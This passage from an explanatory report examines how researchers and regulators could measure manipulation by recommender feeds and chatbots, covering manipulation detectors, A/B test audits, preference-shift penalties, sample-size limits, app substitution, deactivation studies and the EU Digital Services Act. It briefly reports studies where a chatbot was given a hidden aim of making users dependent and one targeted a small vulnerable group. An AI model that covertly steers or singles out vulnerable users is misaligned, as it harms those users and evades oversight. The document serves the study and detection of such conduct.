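A model's rate of manipulative replies was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The study could not test whether the rate predicted actual harm because, to avoid putting anyone at risk, the researchers used fictitious funds and supplements and told participants so at the end. Akbulut and colleagues still recommend measuring manipulative replies as well as outcomes, because they argue that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails.

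*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on AI, or benign. The researchers ran existing manipulation detectors on the transcripts and compared the results with how far each person's opinion had moved. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero. The strongest, 0.137, came from a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was and accounts for about 2% of the variation in opinion change.

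Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the person's new opinion directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But an opinion can change for good reasons, so a tool that predicts change would still need some way to tell advice from manipulation. The researchers also measured opinion change only straight after the conversation.

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't predict how far people's views will move. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics to users while they talked to a chatbot. Users with the interface moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the chatbot was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for users without it. Comparing people with and without such warnings could also test whether an influence is covert, although warnings may make people discount honest arguments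 too.

### What a company can check from inside

A company can keep a random group of users on an older version of its feed for months and compare them with everyone else. Such comparisons at YouTube and Facebook revealed effects that two-week tests had missed. To find manipulation, the company has to compare measures other than use, such as how many people set themselves time limits or say their time was well spent. If people with the new version spend more time on the feed but are less satisfied with that time, the extra use may be a result of manipulation.

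As with the experiments on social media feeds, even a long comparison does not measure how earlier versions affected users' tastes or how the new ranking affects what creators post.

The company can also examine why versions won their A/B tests. Suppose a new version raises average viewing from 60 minutes a day to 61.2, a gain of 2%. Everyone may be watching slightly longer, or 2% of users may have doubled their viewing to two hours while nobody else changed. An engineer can tell which happened only by splitting the gain by user. Reviewing a year of winning versions could show whether they tended to increase late-night use or lower users' satisfaction. Such a pattern would be evidence that the testing process favours compulsive use, even if no employee intended it. Where a company automates its experiments, as YouTube does, software would have to do much of this work, and it would find only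 the patterns someone had programmed it to look for.

Both checks come after users have already been exposed to the new version. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate the effect on users' preferences before launch:

1. A model learns from past records to infer what users like from the lists they saw and the items they chose.
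2. The new recommender system picks a list for a simulated user, and the model predicts the user's choice.
3. The model adds that choice to the user's history, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and repeats the process.

The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with a baseline of change they consider acceptable:

shift = total value of the chosen items to the user as she has become − their value to the user she would have been under the baseline

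In an invented example, a feed leads someone to choose a gambling video that she now values at 0.9. With her baseline tastes she would have valued it at 0.2, so the choice adds 0.7 to the shift. A cooking video she would value at 0.9 either way adds nothing.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Their baselines were the users' original tastes and the tastes the users would have developed from random recommendations.

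| Recommender system | Value by the user's current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for large shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned the most engagement, but judged by either baseline, its users ended up choosing things they would not have valued. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept willingly.

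Those figures rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the method had to learn this from records, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the unpenalised system. Real users would be harder to model. The researchers also designed the simulation so that systems would be rewarded for changing people's tastes, and they assumed a known rule for how people choose.

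### Choosing a baseline

People's interests change anyway, so a feed's effect should be measured against how similar people change under a different feed, not against no change. The choice of comparison can greatly alter the result, including whether the feed seems to have raised or lowered someone's interest in a topic. Suppose politics makes up 20% of what a woman reads when she joins a platform and 35% a year later, after an election. Compared with no change, the feed seems to have added 15 percentage points. If similar people with random recommendations reached 30%, the feed added only 5 points compared with random recommendations. If similar people with a chronological feed reached 38%, the feed lowered her share by 3 points compared with a chronological one.

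Carroll and colleagues would ideally look at how tastes develop when people can see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so they look at how tastes develop under random recommendations instead.

A baseline of random recommendations is not neutral, because it reflects whatever creators have produced. If creators have learned to make clickbait, a random feed will be full of it, and a feed that helped people avoid clickbait would show a large shift away from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they intend a flag as a reason to look more closely. A change that looks large against several baselines deserves more suspicion than one that looks large against only one.

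### Asking people what they want to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that no baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They recommend finding out people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he enjoyed them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed that gave him a taste for mushrooms would change his preferences a lot, and he would be grateful. Someone who enjoys gambling videos but wishes they didn't is in the opposite position.

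Ashton and Franklin suggest that a platform could warn people how a recommendation may change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. The "Not Interested" button is a crude version of this, and Kaplan and colleagues in effect tested how well TikTok follows such feedback.

A system might change the meta-preferences too, which would make manipulation harder to detect. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender system could shift them. It therefore helps to ask people about them both before and after they use the system. If people say in advance that they don't want to follow politics all day, and still say so after a year of doing it, the feed has probably worked against them. If they opposed the change beforehand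 but approve of it afterwards, they may have discovered something worthwhile, or the system may have caused their approval. The answers aren't enough to tell these cases apart, but they do show which changes need a closer look.

### When only a few users are affected

All these methods can fail if a system harms only a small group, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues where a chatbot singled out 2% of its simulated users. Suppose a feed raises compulsive use by 0.5 SD in 2% of its users and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD. For an experiment with two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is:

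n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (average effect in SD)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 SD requires about 157,000 people per group. If researchers can identify the affected users beforehand and study only them, they need about 63 per group. Imperfect screening also greatly reduces the number of people needed.

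| Share of participants who are affected | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| 50% | 0.25 SD | 250 |
| 100% | 0.5 SD | 63 |

A large platform can easily run the first of these experiments, but outside researchers rarely can. The six-month study of alternative rankings by Stray and colleagues had only 9,386 participants in total. A platform that detects an average effect of 0.01 SD may dismiss it as trivial, even though the average would be the same if everyone were very slightly affected or a few people were badly affected.

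An auditor who checks individual accounts can miss the manipulation. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 100 accounts will include none of them 13% of the time (0.98^100), and the auditor would need 149 accounts to bring that below 5%. Even when the sample includes an affected user, the auditor may not recognise them. If compulsive use follows a bell curve, about 31% of unaffected users are already more than 0.5 standard deviations above average, so someone whom the feed has pushed up by that amount won't stand out.

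Researchers are more likely to find manipulation if they test the cases where they expect harm. They can build test accounts that behave like people who are lonely or trying to stop gambling. They can also ask a chatbot the same question as users with different backgrounds and compare the answers. A benchmark that sends only isolated messages, with no information about the user, will miss a chatbot that treats vulnerable users differently.

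If nobody knows which users are vulnerable, analysts can search the data for groups with unusually large effects, but some will appear by chance. With 20 independent groups and no real effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Analysts can guard against this by searching one half of the data and testing what they find on the other half.

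## How to measure the combined effect of many systems

An experiment on one feed usually leaves every other feed, app and chatbot unchanged. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the experiment can miss effects that appear only when many users, producers or platforms change together.

In the experiments on social media feeds, participants kept their old habits and the publishers they read behaved as before. People who use one app less also tend to turn to a similar one. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that researchers can never isolate a control group from the choices of treated users. If people with a calmer feed share calmer posts, their friends in the control group read those posts too, and the experiment understates the new ranking's effect.

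### Giving up one feed out of five

A simple example shows how switching between apps affects an experiment's result. A woman spends 30 minutes a day on each of five similar feeds, which together lower her well-being by 0.2 SD. She gives up one of them but spends 18 of the freed minutes on the other four, so her total time falls from 150 minutes to 138, or 8%. If the effect is proportional to exposure, an experiment on people like her would measure an improvement of 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 SD.

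For any number of equally used feeds, k, and any share of the freed time that moves to the other feeds, s:

measured effect = combined effect × (1 − s)/k

By the usual formula for sample size, researchers would need about 390 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD and about 61,000 to detect one of 0.016 SD. Testing the feeds one at a time and adding up the results would also underestimate the combined effect. Five such experiments would give 5 × 0.016 = 0.08 SD, less than half the true 0.2 SD, because people in each experiment would spend most of the freed time on the other four feeds.

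Real effects may not be proportional to exposure. If one feed is enough to keep someone awake, giving up one of five changes nothing. If the harm comes from constantly switching between apps, giving up one might help more than the formula implies.

### Where the freed time goes

Researchers can measure how much time moves between apps by blocking one app and recording all other phone use. Aridor (2022), in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, did this in 2021 with 410 people, most of them from university research pools. Software on their Android phones blocked either Instagram or YouTube for one or two weeks. People without Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps. People without YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps but no more on other entertainment apps. Total phone use fell in both groups, so other apps did not fully replace the blocked one.

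Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, ran a larger experiment in June 2023 with 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users. They offered half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from the app over four weeks. The Facebook users offered payment spent about 50 minutes a day less on the app than the control group.

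| Where the time went | Time cut from Facebook | Time cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| To the other of these two apps, or Snapchat | 6% | 16% |
| To all other phone apps | 55% | 55% |

Games gained the most time from Facebook, and YouTube gained the most from Instagram. Time "off the phone" includes time on other devices, so some of it may have gone to feeds on a computer.

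The right value of s therefore depends on the effect being measured. An hour that moves from Facebook to a game still counts as exposure for compulsive phone use, but probably not for hostility between political parties, in which case a test on one platform would miss less of the combined effect.

Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in the US government's antitrust case against it, and their results support the company's argument there that it competes with many kinds of app. But Aridor, who did not work with the platforms, also found that people switch between categories of app, though he thinks the market is narrower than the technology companies say.

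### What deactivation studies compare

In a deactivation study, researchers ask some people to leave a platform completely and compare them with others who stay. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two large studies of this kind from before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041 SD, though Reason (2025) notes that this is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The gains seemed to come mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram, but that part of the analysis was exploratory.

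According to Northeastern University, people who left Facebook spent only about nine minutes a day of the freed time offline, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The study therefore compared life with Facebook to life with more of everything else on the phone. (It took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.)

Scaling the result up with the formula above would be reckless, because it gives an implausibly large combined effect. With three equally used feeds and 90% of the freed time going to the other two, 0.06 SD would become 1.8 SD. More likely, the apps aren't interchangeable, and Facebook was somewhat worse for these people than what replaced it. The study is good evidence about that difference but provides little evidence about the apps' combined effect.

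### When everyone leaves at once

People may switch even more when their friends leave too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), using the uncertainty in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok. They asked 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 how much they would have to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. Each person answered for three situations: TikTok stays, they alone leave it, or the ban removes it for everyone. Some then received a real offer based on their answers.

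The table shows the percentage who valued the other app more than if TikTok stayed, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| Other app | They alone leave TikTok | Everyone leaves TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | 14.8 |

Snapchat, which people use mostly for messages, was a substitute for TikTok when everybody left TikTok, but not when one person did. In a follow-up survey, most people asked about Snapchat said that friends moving there would matter most, while most people asked about YouTube said that video makers moving there would. An experiment on scattered individuals doesn't cause their friends or video makers to move.

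The same researchers also studied a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago, in which 808 students, about 11% of undergraduates, agreed to limit their combined time on Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day. For every 10 minutes that participants cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps, compared with about 1 to 4 minutes in studies of individuals. This figure is shaky because it comes from only the 106 students who sent in usable screenshots, there was no control group, and Bursztyn and Gentzkow hold shares in the company that ran the challenge.

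If it is roughly right, removing one platform for a whole community solves the problem of friends who stay behind, but more of the freed time goes to rival platforms. With s at 0.86, the experiment with five feeds would find an effect of less than 0.006 SD. To measure a system-wide effect, researchers would have to change several platforms for the same community.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

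Another approach is to ask people what they would pay for a platform to disappear from their community. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. As in the TikTok study, the researchers drew a random price and held students to their answers, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. The table gives the average answer among each platform's users for four weeks without that platform.

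| Who quits | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask the others to quit | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A student can therefore demand $55 to leave TikTok and still be willing to pay for everyone to leave it, because the $55 is partly compensation for being the only one missing. Students who used a platform but wished it didn't exist most often said they used it for fear of missing out. Most non-users would also have paid to get rid of the platforms (83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram), so other people's use seems to make non-users worse off too. Bursztyn and Handel's team call this a product market trap. They found no sign of one for a maps app, which only 5% of students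 would rather live without.

This is strong evidence that heavy use doesn't prove benefit, at least among students. It doesn't show manipulation, because a party that all your friends attend creates the same pressure even if the host exploits no one. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of engagement-based ranking from the effect of having friends on the app.

About 60% of TikTok's users attached a negative value to its presence on campus for those four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have preferred a shared temporary break to a permanent one. Because students considered one platform at a time, those who wanted TikTok gone may also have expected to meet the same friends on Instagram. To measure the combined effect, researchers could ask students what they would pay to have all such feeds removed at once.

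### Randomising schools and regions

Researchers can include the effect of friends in an experiment by randomising groups of people who know each other. For example, they might turn off engagement-based ranking on every major feed for all pupils at some schools and leave other schools as they are. The Chicago challenge resembled such a trial without the comparison schools.

What an experiment can capture depends on the size of the groups it randomises. Randomising circles of friends would capture what friends pass on to each other, and randomising schools would also capture what pupils expect of one another. Neither would give a national publisher much reason to change its headlines. Measuring how producers respond requires groups that make up a large part of their audience, such as regions with their own language and media, and there are few of those to randomise.

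Group trials also need more people, because members of a group resemble each other. If each group has m members and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups:

people needed = number for an individual trial × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 pupils per school and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.02, a trial that randomises schools needs roughly three times as many pupils as one that randomises individuals. Researchers would need about 12 schools in each arm to detect the full 0.2 SD effect of changing all five feeds, but about 1,800 in each arm to detect the effect of changing only one, if that effect were 0.016 SD.

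### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

When a service opens in some places before others, researchers can study whole communities without running an experiment. Facebook started in 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the public in 2006. According to the American Economic Association, this staggered launch let economists estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

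The method compares changes. In an invented example, the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 20% to 25% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 23% at one still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook.

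*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health and made them more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Todesco, in *Caution*, reports the effect as a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in generalised anxiety disorder. The likely cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

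The estimate covers everyone on campus, including students who never joined, and there were few similar services to switch to. But Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused the harm. The study shows that a whole community can be worse off after a social network arrives, and its method would work for newer products. If a company launches a companion chatbot country by country, researchers can make the same kind of comparison, provided that someone measures well-being before the launch.

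### Changing several platforms, for longer

The most direct test of a combined effect is to change each of two platforms alone, and both together. In a hypothetical trial, researchers measure how many minutes people spend on their phones after midnight.

| | Platform B unchanged | Platform B changed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A unchanged | 60 | 57 |
| Platform A changed | 57 | 40 |

Changing either platform alone saves 3 minutes, but changing both saves 20. Adding the results of two separate tests would predict a saving of only 6. The other 14 minutes are a joint effect that neither company could find by testing its own product. A trial that can detect this effect is expensive, because detecting a joint effect takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

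The six-month study by Stray and colleagues changed rankings on three platforms at once, but only for scattered individuals. Companies can run much longer tests. Since 2013, Meta has shown no adverts to a randomly chosen group of Facebook and Instagram users. Goodman and colleagues used this group to estimate that adverts reduce average use by 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 on Instagram. A company that can give up advertising revenue from some users for over a decade could also give some users a chronological feed for as long. That would show how habits build up over years, though the users' friends and the publishers they read would still be responding to the ranked feed.

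### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a platform can change what people do. They define it as:

P = sup over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what that user would do if the company took action f, such as introducing a new ranking. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E is the expected value. P is the largest average difference across all N users that any available action could produce (the supremum, or sup). If one ranking would change people's daily viewing of gambling videos by an average of 3 minutes and another by 10, P is at least 10 minutes. Any single experiment therefore gives a lower bound on P.

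Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power gains little by steering its users, so it can do nearly as well by learning from their existing behaviour. A company with a lot of performative power may profit from changing that behaviour, and it can use A/B tests to find out how.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated this power for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before the page appeared, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half, and the loss was 66% when the page also had adverts or shopping boxes. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but was less certain because participants rarely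 used it. If the top result normally gets 40 clicks per 100 searches (an invented figure), a 42% fall removes about 17 of them, so P is at least 0.17 on this measure.

That is considerable power over which page people open. But the measure counts welcome and harmful changes alike, so it doesn't show that the search engine manipulates people.

Regulators studying many platforms might want to add up their values of P. This works in a simple market that Hardt and colleagues describe, where each person randomly picks one of several identical companies. If a monopoly could change average viewing by 10 minutes, each of five such companies could change it by 2, and the total is still 10.

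The sum can be far off when people use several services:

- A reader will hear about a news story unless all five of her feeds drop it. Each feed alone has no power over whether she hears about it, so the sum is zero, but together they have complete power.
- Each of five feeds could keep her up an hour later, but she would never stay up more than an hour late. The sum is five hours and the true figure is one.
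- One feed could make her more conservative and another more liberal by the same amount. The distances add up, although the two changes would cancel out.

A better measure would let f stand for a set of changes, one on each platform, and estimate their combined effect. That effect could be large even if each company's own power were close to zero, as Hardt and colleagues note for rival companies that start to collude. But this would still measure what the companies could do if they acted together. To measure the effect they have already had unintentionally, researchers would have to replace the current rankings on all the platforms with a neutral alternative and see how much people changed.

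### Data under the Digital Services Act

Only the companies have detailed records of what each person saw over several years. The Centre for Future Generations complains that platforms tell courts the published research is inconclusive while withholding the data that could settle the question.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

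The main studies of switching and collective effects did not use Article 40. Aridor and both of Bursztyn's teams relied on participants' phones and answers, and Goodman and colleagues used Meta's own data. The article gives researchers access to data but no right to run an experiment, and a researcher who obtained records from five platforms would still need a lawful way to match each person's records across them. Data donated from a person's whole phone avoids the matching problem, but the usual tracking software records only how long the person used each app, not what the app showed them.

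A chatbot company has data-access duties under Article 40 only if the Commission designates its service as a very large platform or search engine, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Even if the Commission designates that feature, it is unclear whether researchers could request conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web, which include most of the emotional conversations that raise concern about manipulation.

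### Telling joint manipulation from popularity or one company's design

If people in one country start using their phones much later at night, there are at least three possible explanations, which predict different observations. The apps may have improved. One company may have designed a feature to keep people up. Or several companies, each testing its own product, may have adopted features that together weaken people's self-control.

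| Observation | Popularity | One company's design | Unplanned joint manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers offer people limits on all their apps | Few people use them | People mainly limit that company's app | People limit many apps |
| One company removes its feature for everyone | Users miss it | Late-night use falls | Late-night use moves to rival apps |
| All the companies remove such features | Users miss them | The fall is little more than when the one company acts | The fall is much larger than after any single removal |
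| Launch records | Features won because users valued them | Staff chose the feature to keep people up | Features won on use at several companies, and nobody looked into why |

No single row is enough to show unplanned manipulation. Many people would also limit several apps if one company had invented a compulsive feature and its rivals had deliberately copied it, so investigators would need to know when each company launched the feature and where the idea came from. A larger fall when all the companies act could be due to switching alone, as in the example with five feeds, and people switch between harmless games too. The third row is therefore evidence of manipulation only if the first shows that people were using the apps against their own wishes.

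A company's records of rejected versions could be even more informative than its records of launches. Several companies might each have tested a version that people used less but rated higher months later, then dropped it because use fell. In that case, popularity would be a poor explanation. The case for joint manipulation would be weak if the versions people used most were also the ones they still rated highest months later.
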